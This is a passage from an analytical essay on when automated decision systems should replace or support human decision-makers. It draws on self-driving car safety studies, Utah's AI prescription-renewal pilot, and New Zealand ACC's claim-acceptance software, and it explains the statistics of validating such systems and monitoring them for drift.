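RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) applies this argument to driving. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute, modelled road deaths, taking account of how quickly self-driving cars improve, how quickly people buy them and how much they drive. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars go on sale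 in 2040. Adoption is then faster, and they cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios and found that introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early introduction could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

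This is a strong argument against waiting for near perfection, but not against waiting until a system outperforms people, because the cars in the early scenario already do. It counts against Zerilli and colleagues only to the extent that they demand a wide margin. The figures are also for cars that drive themselves. A car that steers but needs its driver to watch the road could be safer than an unaided driver only as long as the driver keeps watching, so its supporters cannot cite the 1.1 million lives as evidence for it.

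Several of the model's assumptions don't fit other decisions well. The cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because their software learns from experience. Engineers also know that something went wrong when a car crashes. When a benefits program wrongly refuses people who never appeal, its staff get no such signal, and the program could repeat the mistake for years.

The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or speeding. If drunk drivers covered 2% of the miles and caused 30% of the deaths, sober drivers would be almost 30% safer than average, and a car only 10% safer than average would be about a quarter more dangerous than a sober driver. Whether the car saved lives at first would depend on who bought it. Zerilli and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the system with a proficient person, but that standard means a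 longer wait, during which drunk drivers continue to kill people.

Public reaction could also reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash might halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right moment for deployment was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that her husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, and states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.

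### What an average leaves out

A system can outperform people overall and still make some people worse off. For example, 1,000 of an agency's 10,000 claimants might be seasonal workers, whose irregular incomes cause errors in the program's decisions. The program decides 200 of their claims wrongly, compared with 100 for the officers. Among the other 9,000 claimants, the program makes 300 errors and the officers 700. The program makes fewer errors in total, 500 compared with 800, but seasonal workers are twice as likely to get a wrong decision from the program as from an officer.

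A defender of the program could point out that delay would harm the larger group in the same way, by exposing them to 400 avoidable errors. But the agency doesn't have to choose between the groups. It could apply the rule to each group and have officers keep deciding seasonal workers' claims, which would reduce the total to 400. This works only if the agency knows which claimants the program serves badly, and many agencies would not have thought to count seasonal workers separately.

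Rare disasters are harder to deal with because they may not appear in the average. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year, and its officers get 2% wrong, or 20,000. A program normally gets 1% wrong, but about once in ten years a faulty update makes it wrongly refuse another 80,000 people. Even with the disaster included, the program averages 18,000 errors a year, fewer than the officers. But in nine years out of ten it would appear to make half as many errors as they do, and a one-year trial would probably miss the problem. The disaster would also be worse than the same number of errors spread over a decade, because 80,000 people would need help at once from an appeals office staffed for far fewer.

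Human errors tend to be more scattered than a program's, because officers have different habits and blind spots and rarely all start making the same mistake at once. An agency that replaces them with one program loses that variety, but it can recover some protection without reading every file. Someone who watches the daily refusal rate would quickly notice tens of thousands of extra refusals, even if they couldn't judge individual claims better than the program.

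That person has to stay in place after the system passes its test. Zerilli and colleagues mention a system in Washington, D.C., that ran for 14 years from 2004 before anyone successfully challenged it in court. A 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system. Organisations can become complacent too, and a system's reputation for outperforming people may encourage this.

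### Good performance without control

Even if a program keeps passing every test for every group, there may be nobody in control of it. Zerilli and colleagues assume that effective control is always desirable, yet their rule of holding a system back until it outperforms people allows a supervisor to approve everything. Such a supervisor has no more control over a superb program than over a terrible one. The rule usefully limits the damage from losing control, but it does not restore control.

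Losing control of a task to a machine that does it better may be no cause for worry, judging by the automatic gearbox. Drivers lost control of gear changes but kept control of the journey, which is what they cared about. Everyone agreed on what changing gear was for, so drivers had no reason to object to a machine that did it better.

In parole decisions, by contrast, a program may predict reoffending better than any judge, but someone still has to choose how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison. People who agree on every fact may disagree about that cut-off, so "better than human" has a clear meaning only for the prediction, which has a right answer. If the court follows the program automatically, whoever set the cut-off has in effect decided how to trade a prisoner's liberty against public safety.

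Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a legislator or designer could have meaningful control over such a system without reviewing any cases. But someone would have to choose the cut-off openly, understand what the program could do and accept responsibility for its effects. Good test results would not be enough, because a parole program could be accurate for irrelevant reasons, like an image classifier that identifies wolves by the snow behind them. If no one were accountable for the program, having an officer sign its decisions would only hide that.

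Some people also think that anyone facing prison or the loss of an income has a right to a human judgement, even if it is less accurate. A person can listen to an explanation that fits no category, make an exception and give reasons that the person affected can dispute. Some of those affected might value that more than a few percentage points of accuracy, while others might prefer the decision that is more likely to be right, particularly if they urgently need the money. Better performance figures cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe each other when they exercise power.

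Agencies can reduce the conflict by offering a human decision to those who ask for one. If 500 of 10,000 refusals are wrong, and half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal but only 5% of the others do, officers will receive 725 appeals, about a third of them justified. Officers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 10% of correct refusals would then correct 150 decisions and wrongly overturn about 48. If they reviewed all 10,000 refusals, they would correct 300 and wrongly overturn 950. Human review on request can therefore improve accuracy even where reviewing every refusal would reduce it. However, it does not help the 250 wrongly refused claimants who do not appeal, perhaps because they trust the program or are put off by the forms.

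## How can a system be shown to outperform people?

An agency that will not use a program until it outperforms officers needs a way to tell when it does. The agency could compare how many mistakes each makes, but the result depends on which cases they decide, which officers take part and how the agency determines the correct answers.

### What makes a comparison fair

To show that a program outperforms officers, a test must have both decide the same cases. If the program gets 2% of simple claims wrong and officers get 10% of complicated claims wrong, the program has the lower error rate, but the officers might have got only 1% of the simple claims wrong. Both also need the information they would have in real use. An officer who normally telephones a claimant's former employer will do worse in a test that provides only the written file.

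Whether a program outperforms people can depend on the mix of cases. If a program is right on 99% of simple claims and 70% of complicated ones, and officers are right on 95% and 90%, the program is more accurate overall when one claim in 20 is complicated (97.6% against 94.8%). In a test where half the claims are complicated, the officers are more accurate (92.5% against 84.5%). An agency should therefore test on the mix it actually receives, or reweight the results to match it.

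Counting all errors equally can also mislead. If, as before, a wrong refusal does £2,000 of harm and a wrong payment does £200, a program that makes 80 wrong refusals and 20 wrong payments does £164,000 of harm. Officers who make 40 wrong refusals and 160 wrong payments do £112,000 of harm, despite making twice as many errors.

A claim that a system outperforms people means little unless it specifies which people. If the average officer gets 10% of claims wrong, the best officer 4% and a pair of officers working together 3%, a program that gets 6% wrong outperforms only the average officer. The relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise decide the case, which may be a specialist for difficult claims and whoever is on duty for the rest.

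Someone also has to establish the right answers. If the agency scores a program by how often it agrees with officers, the program loses points whenever it avoids one of their mistakes.

### How many decisions does it take?

Rare errors require very large tests. Suppose a program decides n claims and an auditor finds no mistakes. If its true error rate is p and the claims are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

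(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If officers make one error in 1,000 claims, the program must make about 3,000 decisions without an error before the agency can be 95% confident that it is no worse than the officers. If the program makes one error, the number rises to about 4,700, and if it makes two, to about 6,300.

Even these figures apply only if the program is far better than the officers. If it makes only 20% fewer errors than they do, the agency needs roughly 140,000 decisions to have a four-in-five chance of showing the difference.

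The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who catches half of them would need to check 6,000 decisions without finding an error. The formula doesn't work if the cases are too alike. If one factory laid off 3,000 workers on the same day, the agency could learn little from their claims about how the system handles anyone else's.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American road deaths were running at about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a car would need

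3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe by that measure. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. That would lengthen the required distance by roughly a tenth.

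### Driverless cars

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The calculation applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. The national death rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

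Researchers can reach a conclusion sooner by counting more common types of crash. The newest peer-reviewed comparison that does this is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, in which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles for Waymo. Its cars had significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At junctions, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Their crash rate was not significantly higher in any of 11 crash types.

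Waymo's figures to June 2026, calculated with the same methods, show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage in the same cities. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive most, and for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report. The second adjustment raises the human crash rate, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

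The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 200. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 59% and 75%.

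IIHS's main difficulty was deciding what counted as a crash. Companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside as it enters a car park, while people fail to report around half of their crashes. IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes. Others might judge differently, but the overall advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes.

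The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than people's in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses use different outcomes and benchmarks, so both could be right. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction IIHS found in San Francisco.

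The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two other limits of that study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period, and they often travelled empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This answers the second objection well, but answering the first requires data from freeway driving.

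Streetsblog SF also considers the average human driver far too low a bar. Waymo has compared its software with an alert, sober driver in simulations, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate. Even so, the gap would still be large against a considerably stricter baseline. If sober drivers' crash rate were 30% below average, an 82% reduction against the average driver would be a reduction of about 74% against them.

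All this evidence concerns Waymo, so a regulator cannot use it to show that another company's cars outperform people. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate crash rates because neither company published its mileage.

### When the outcome depends on the decision

Anyone can see whether a car crashed, but in bail decisions the judge's choice determines which outcomes can be observed. The court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

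Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released fail, meaning they miss their trial or commit a crime. A program would also release 700 people, 600 of whom the judges released too. Of those 600, 90 fail. The program would outperform the judges if fewer than 50 of the other 100 would have failed, but the judges jailed those 100, so there can be no record of how many would have.

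A researcher might assume that these 100 people resemble released defendants with similar files. If 15% of them would have failed, the program's total would be 105 failures, a quarter fewer than the judges'. But a judge may have jailed someone because of a threat in the courtroom that never entered the file. If the judges had such reasons and 60% would have failed, the program's total would be 150 failures, more than the judges'.

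Differences between judges provide a partial solution. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. A researcher can take the people the lenient judge released and let the program choose which of them to jail until 70% of that judge's defendants remain released. Everyone the program would release has a known outcome, so the researcher can compare its failures with the strict judge's. But this tests only how well the program chooses additional people to jail, not whether it could safely release people the lenient judge jailed.

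A benefits agency has the same problem when it refuses claims, because it rarely learns which refused claimants qualified. But it can thoroughly investigate a random sample of refusals, which is easier to justify than releasing defendants at random.

### The examples from 2019

Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2019 that software for medical diagnosis and predicting court cases was arguably approaching better-than-human performance, but their examples were weaker evidence than they appeared.

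One program predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. The example included no figure for people predicting the same cases, so it could not show that the program outperformed anyone. The program also took its text from published judgments, which the court writes after deciding the case. The summary of the facts in a judgment may therefore lean towards the outcome, and a lawyer advising a client before the hearing would not have that summary.

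The US Supreme Court example was fairer, because the program and the experts predicted the same cases in advance. The program did beat the experts, 75% to 60%, but on only 68 cases from a single term, so its long-run accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 63% to 85%. The court also overturns roughly two-thirds of the rulings it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would beat 60% in a typical term. The experiment is better evidence that the experts predicted poorly than that the program predicted well.

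The medical example was a system that distinguished people who would develop Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with over 80% accuracy, up to a decade before symptoms. Zerilli and colleagues said that this vastly outperformed the ablest pathologist attempting "anything similar", but they cited no test in which pathologists judged the same patients. The mix of cases also matters. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 will develop the disease, and the system correctly classifies 80% of each group. It will flag 160 people correctly and 1,960 wrongly, so only about one in 13 of those it flags will develop the disease.

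Their expectation about diagnosis has held up better than this example. In Microsoft's study, MAI-DxO did much better than physicians on the same cases. The bigger change since 2019 is in driving. There is now stronger evidence that Waymo's cars outperform people on city streets than there was for any of the legal or medical examples.

### Releasing a system in stages

An organisation can collect evidence from real cases before it trusts a system to act alone. In a staged release, people check every decision at first and then a sample, and the organisation gives the system independence only if its record is good enough.

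Utah began such a trial in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a release in three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a first phase of 250 patients in total.

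Either number is small, because even after 250 faultless renewals the upper bound on the error rate would still be 1.2%, or about one patient in 83. Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class at least prevents a good record with one kind of drug from hiding a bad record with another.

The trial was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

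These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the AI outperforms doctors. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so second opinions could raise the 91% but never lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they relied on information that its AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask. Doctors may also become complacent after reviewing many sound renewals, which would raise agreement without any improvement in the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That suggests the AI is about as good as a typical reviewer, if the reviews were careful. The state has started an independent evaluation.

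A better test would have some doctors decide each request without seeing the AI's answer, and other doctors judge both answers without knowing which came from the AI. It would also follow patients long enough to see what happened to them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the trial immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctors who judge only whether today's renewal is reasonable would probably miss that harm. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch, but that review cannot replace following patients afterward.

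Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 requires 3,000 checked decisions, so the company would have to process 30,000 renewals, and 27,000 of those would reach patients unchecked. Staged release limits the harm that an untested system can do, but a short first stage leaves much of the testing until after the system has begun to act alone.

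### Drift

Doctronic's co-founder said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. That may well improve it, but the agreement rates describe only the version that doctors reviewed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list about system safety, Strigini similarly points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo pools its 271 million miles across many software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison. It tests each new release separately before putting it on the road.

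Performance can also change while the software stays the same, which engineers call drift. A benefits program that learned from payslips may start making mistakes when employers change their format, or when more claimants work for delivery apps. Claimants may also learn which phrases lead to payment. The human baseline can drift too. If officers get worse at deciding claims because they rarely do it, the program will appear to improve by comparison even if its own error rate is rising.

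The agency therefore has to keep checking a random sample of decisions. Appeals cannot replace these checks because they miss the people who accept a wrong refusal and nearly everyone who receives a wrong payment. The checkers should decide each sampled case before seeing the program's answer, or they may approve its mistakes.

Suppose a program normally gets 1% of claims wrong, and the agency checks 300 claims a month. The agency should expect to find about three errors a month. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more in a month, it will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the error rate triples, the agency has about a 79% chance of noticing within one month and about a 96% chance within two. For a program that normally makes one error in 1,000 claims, the same protection would take 3,000 checks a month.

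Such a sample can also miss a failure confined to a small group. If seasonal workers make up 2% of claimants, a monthly sample of 300 will include about six of them, and the program could get half their claims wrong without setting off the alarm. The agency would have to sample extra claims from groups it has reason to worry about.

Regulators receive a report of almost every driverless car crash but cannot easily interpret the reports. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read crash descriptions by hand. They consider this unworkable for a rapidly growing fleet. IIHS wants a national system that records crashes and mileage in a standard form. Without the mileage, a regulator who sees crashes double cannot tell whether the cars have become more dangerous or have driven twice as far.

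## How can a decision be divided between people and machines?

Zerilli and colleagues use border control to explain task decomposition, which means breaking a decision into parts and giving each part to the person or machine that does it better. Deciding whether to admit someone to a country involves verifying a passport, clearing goods through customs and detecting drugs. At airports with SmartGate, an automated gate checks passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs look for things travellers should not be carrying. If the gate verifies passports reliably, officers can leave that task to it and concentrate on everything else.

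This is the form of partial automation that Zerilli and colleagues favour. They expect people with absorbing work of their own to stay more engaged than people who watch a screen, and they propose six principles for dividing the work:

- Division of labour: everyone knows which parts belong to people and which to the machine.
- Complementarity: each part goes to whichever is better suited to it, and people keep out of the machine's part.
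- Dynamism: where both are competent, they can hand work back and forth, which also gives people practice.
- Co-evolution: designers leave users room to adapt the tool as their needs change.
- Pragmatism: the tool fits existing practices, even ones that look old-fashioned beside it.
- Context-sensitivity: an organisation weighs the other principles differently for different decisions.

Complementarity has the longest history. In 1951, a report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of material for a long time, drawing general rules from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many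 things at once.

Some of the human strengths on the Fitts list are now strengths of machines. Databases hold far more than anyone can remember, and machine learning is largely a way of drawing general rules from cases. Zerilli and colleagues' 2019 list of human strengths is also becoming outdated. It includes communication and symbolic reasoning, but language models now write clear letters and solve difficult mathematical problems. Even a lasting human strength may not suit a particular decision. Zerilli and colleagues point out that intuition may be excellent for casting an actor but a poor guide to whether a defendant will reoffend. An agency would do better to test people and machines on each part of a decision than to rely on a general list.

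### Why a smaller part is not a safer one

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people aren't necessarily less complacent when a machine handles only a small part of a decision. The flight simulation described earlier suggests the same, because people had plenty of absorbing work of their own and those with steady software still missed most of its failures. If a passport gate accepts one forged passport in 50, officers who are busy with luggage will probably not catch it.

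Partial automation works only if each automated part does better than a human on its own, so that nobody has to supervise it. Dividing a decision makes this easier, because a machine is more likely to excel at a narrow task than a broad one. Narrow tasks are often easier to test as well. For example, a machine's judgement that a passport is genuine can be checked against a right answer, but the decision to admit its holder may be partly a matter of judgement.

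Small errors add up when a decision is split into several automated parts. If there are ten parts, each 99% accurate, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, almost 10% of decisions will be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. An agency that tests each part separately should also test the whole.

If no machine is good enough to check passports on its own, officers can still use an imperfect scanner, but they have to check every passport themselves with its help. Zerilli and colleagues call this a supplementary arrangement, because the person and the machine work on the same question, as when a judge uses a risk score. The agency needs enough officers to do this, because officers who are responsible for passports but only have time to check luggage can't properly supervise the scanner.

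### Automatic acceptance in New Zealand

New Zealand has a compulsory accident scheme that pays for treatment and lost earnings regardless of fault. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs it, receives about two million claims a year. Staff used to process every claim by hand, although they accepted about 96% of them. In September 2018, ACC began letting software accept straightforward claims. Before the launch, Zerilli and colleagues used the plan as their main example of a well-divided decision.

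They describe three checkpoints. The software checks that the claim form is complete, then looks for words that place the accident in a category such as "fall" or "rugby accident", and then decides whether to accept the claim. A claim that fails at any checkpoint goes to a member of staff. ACC (2018) gives the middle step a smaller role in its technical summary. There, the categories are used for statistics and setting levies, and a claim that the software can't categorise still gets its decision while someone fills in the missing fields. The decision uses only certain warning words from the accident description.

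The software decides by calculating an acceptance score, which ACC's website describes as the probability that a person assessing the claim would accept it. ACC built the model from 12 million earlier claims. The diagnosis counts for more than all the other factors combined, which include where the accident happened, how long the person took to claim, and how often ACC has accepted claims from the same clinic. ACC left out gender and ethnicity. It gave very rare diagnoses a weighting of −1,234.5, which guarantees that a person will look at those claims.

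The software accepts any claim that scores above a threshold. If a claim falls just short, the software uses a second score to estimate its complexity, and accepts it if it is simple, because simple claims are cheap and not worth investigating further. All other claims go to staff. The software can never decline a claim, a rule Zerilli and colleagues admired because it turned a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one.

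They also wrote that staff could not do the software's part as accurately. This is hard to show for a model that imitates past decisions. ACC did train it on the latest decision about each claim instead of the first, so it could learn from mistakes that staff later corrected. But if staff had always misunderstood some kind of injury, the software would have learned the same misunderstanding.

### What happened after the launch

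Internal reviews that ACC (2022) released under New Zealand's freedom of information law cover the first two years. In the first year, the software accepted 1.18 million claims automatically, and the share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%. Staff checked about 650 of the software's acceptances a week. After 37,000 checks, they had found seven claims that ACC should have declined, or about one in 5,300. At that rate, about 220 of the first year's automatic acceptances would have been wrong.

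The true number of mistakes could be higher, because the checkers knew the software had accepted each claim, and a mistake counted only if they noticed it and a second team then declined the claim. It could also be lower, because an ACC procedure had staff check claims that scored just above the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. Even if the software made ten times as many mistakes as the checkers found, it would still be right about 99.8% of the time.

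ACC did not hold all its software to this standard. The part that categorised accidents needed only a 50% probability to fill in a field, and in 2019 ACC had to change 31 of its 229 models. One had treated "bit" as a form of "bite", so it recorded people hit by a bit of wood as victims of an animal. No one lost cover because of these mistakes, but they distorted the figures that ACC used to judge whether its injury-prevention programmes were working. Another automated tool assigned claimants to case-management teams. Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025), an independent report for the government, found that ACC was replacing this tool because it sent claims to the wrong teams.

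The division of work between staff and software also changed. At first the software accepted 70% of ordinary claims, which left staff with more work than they could handle. ACC lowered the acceptance threshold after four weeks and again in early 2019, when acceptance reached 90%. It raised the target to 95% when the pandemic closed its offices, reduced it to 93% afterwards, and had returned it to 95% by December 2020. The review that year warned against lowering the threshold again.

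ACC's tests before the launch explain the warning. ACC ranked diagnoses by score. Of the 12,840 with the highest scores, ACC later declined two. Of the 12,840 that the software would add by accepting 90% instead of 80%, ACC later declined 191, mostly because new information had arrived. The software's average accuracy fell only from 99.79% to 99.65%, which could easily hide how much worse the added decisions were.

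### Approving without refusing

Approval-only automation suits decisions in which a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval. Suppose a benefits agency's software would approve 9,000 claims, 30 of them invalid. Officers deciding the same claims would refuse 129 valid ones and approve three invalid ones. At the earlier figures of £2,000 for a wrong refusal and £200 for a wrong approval, the software prevents £258,000 of harm by avoiding the 129 refusals and causes £5,400 by approving 27 more invalid claims. But if each wrong approval did £20,000 of harm, the software would cause £540,000, and officers should keep deciding these claims.

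In many decisions, approving is more dangerous than refusing. A parole board that let a program approve releases but never refuse them would be automating the decisions in which a mistake can get someone killed. In Utah's prescription trial, a renewal may keep a patient on a drug that a doctor would have stopped. In June 2026, New Zealand government officials defended automating some benefit decisions as a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). That description is reasonable for quickly paying an obviously valid claim, but not for refusing a claim.

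Wrong approvals are also easy to overlook, because people rarely appeal a decision to pay them. They can still hurt claimants. ACC may revoke cover if it finds that the approval was wrong, and by then the claimant may have planned months of treatment around that cover.

A rule against automatic refusals also doesn't protect the people whose claims the software holds back. They wait longer, and some wait too long. According to its own figures, ACC declined 2,227 claims from 2018 and 9,136 from 2025 because the time for deciding had expired. Automation may have nothing to do with the increase. The number had already risen from 478 in 2016 to 1,105 in 2017, before the software existed, and the figures don't include a cause.

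American health insurers have used software in the opposite direction. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna identified tests and treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then refused payment for them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the process covered inexpensive services that patients had already received, so it did not deny anyone care.

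Patients who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that a program had led it to cut off nursing care too early, and that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. The company denied that the program made coverage decisions. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong.

Complacent reviewers affect claims differently at ACC and Cigna, even though Cigna could say, as ACC does, that only people refuse claims. ACC's software pays straightforward claims without them, and someone has to find a reason to refuse any of the rest. At Cigna, a doctor who only signed refused the claim and left the patient with the bill. To check whether its division of work is safe, an organisation could start by asking what would happen to each case if the human reviewer agreed with everything.

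### When the machine looks for claims to stop

ACC has since adopted a tool that works more like the insurers' software. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes the tool, called HICO, which uses a language model to read the medical notes and correspondence of people receiving weekly compensation for minor injuries. According to internal documents, it is meant to find claims that clinical advisers can suspend quickly. ACC began testing it in October 2025 and rolled it out in June 2026. A case manager reviews each claim the tool flags and may send the claim to a clinical adviser.

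The first version flagged roughly 80% of the claims it examined, and human checks exposed false positives. ACC settled on a version that flagged about half. Advisers recommended suspending about 15% of the claims they reviewed when staff had chosen them, and 23.5% with HICO. The tool may be better at finding people who no longer qualify, but the way ACC presented the claims could also have influenced the result. During the trial, the tool labelled flagged claims "suspend", and ACC told staff who referred one to ask the adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". The standard wording sent to the adviser was a more neutral question about whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury.

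One of the trial's goals was to increase the share of claims that ended in suspension, so an increase would count as a success even if the suspensions were wrong. ACC itself listed over-reliance by staff among the risks. It could test whether advisers were following the flags or the tool was detecting a real difference between claims by sending them a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims, all with the same neutral question and no label. If advisers still suspended more of the flagged claims, the difference would be real.

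ACC says that people still make every decision. In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), an ACC executive said that half of the roughly 2,100 claims the tool flagged had led to no change. In the other half, ACC had increased, modified or suspended the person's support, but he could not say how often it had done each. The number of suspension letters rose from 26,305 in 2024 to 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of this rise cannot be due to the tool, because it began before the tool's launch, 2,100 claims are far too few to account for it, and ACC says it now also sends these letters when a medical certificate expires.

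A general objection to dividing decisions is that an early output can frame every later judgement, as HICO illustrates. The case manager and the adviser do separate parts of the work, but both start with a claim that a machine has flagged as suspicious. Automation bias can then affect the human part even if nobody asks the machine for a decision. Approval-only software may have a weaker effect of the same kind, since staff know that any claim on their desk was not approved automatically.

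### Decisions that do not divide cleanly

Some decisions depend on how pieces of evidence combine. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is a smuggler, and a new passport, a ticket bought with cash and a vague answer about the trip each independently triple the odds. A person who saw only one of these clues would put the chance of smuggling at about 0.3% and let the traveller through, while someone who saw all three would put it at about 2.6%, which might justify opening a suitcase.

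In most of the known mistakes ACC's software made, the diagnosis was acceptable but the accident described on the form could not have caused the injury. The software had no way to compare the two, though a person reading the whole form might notice the mismatch at once. During testing, ACC added "yawn" to the list of warning words because a yawn isn't an accident.

Dividing the human work more finely can do similar damage. From December 2019, ACC replaced personal case managers for many claimants with teams whose members handled separate tasks. An internal group found in 2022 that this approach was fragmented and did not consistently meet claimants' needs from start to finish. Rehabilitation got worse, although the pandemic contributed. Finity reports that ACC has recruited about 250 people to restore one-to-one case management. This is only indirect evidence about machines, because the reorganisation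 mainly divided work between people. But a claimant whose case is split into separate tasks can have the same trouble whether or not software handles one of them.

### Being left with the hard cases

If machines take the easy cases, people spend all day on difficult ones. Staff lose the rest that simple cases gave them, and new staff have fewer simple cases to learn from. Finity notes that claims staff typically need six to twelve months to become competent. An agency could still send some easy cases to people, which would also provide a check on the software, but it would lose some of the time it had saved.

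The mix of cases that staff see changes too. If ACC's software accepts 95% of ordinary claims, and about 5% of all claims are specialist ones that always go to staff, people decide roughly one claim in ten. ACC still declines about 3% of all claims, so staff who once refused about one claim in 25 would now refuse nearly one in three. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this could make them quicker to refuse valid claims. Finity's interviewees described the opposite tendency at ACC. They said front-line staff were reluctant to question cover or end support even when they had enough information, and Finity thought gaps in skills and clinical support might be the cause. The effect of a new mix of cases is therefore hard to predict from laboratory results alone.

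### Who controls the machine's part?

Zerilli and colleagues want to bar people from interfering with the machine's part of a decision, and think that in many cases people perhaps should not even know its output. This stops people from wrongly overriding a machine that decides better than they do, as they often did in the cases in earlier sections. But Zerilli and colleagues also define control as the ability to correct or stop a system in time, and an officer who can't see or change an output does not have that ability. If a passport gate wrongly rejects a traveller, someone needs the authority to let them through.

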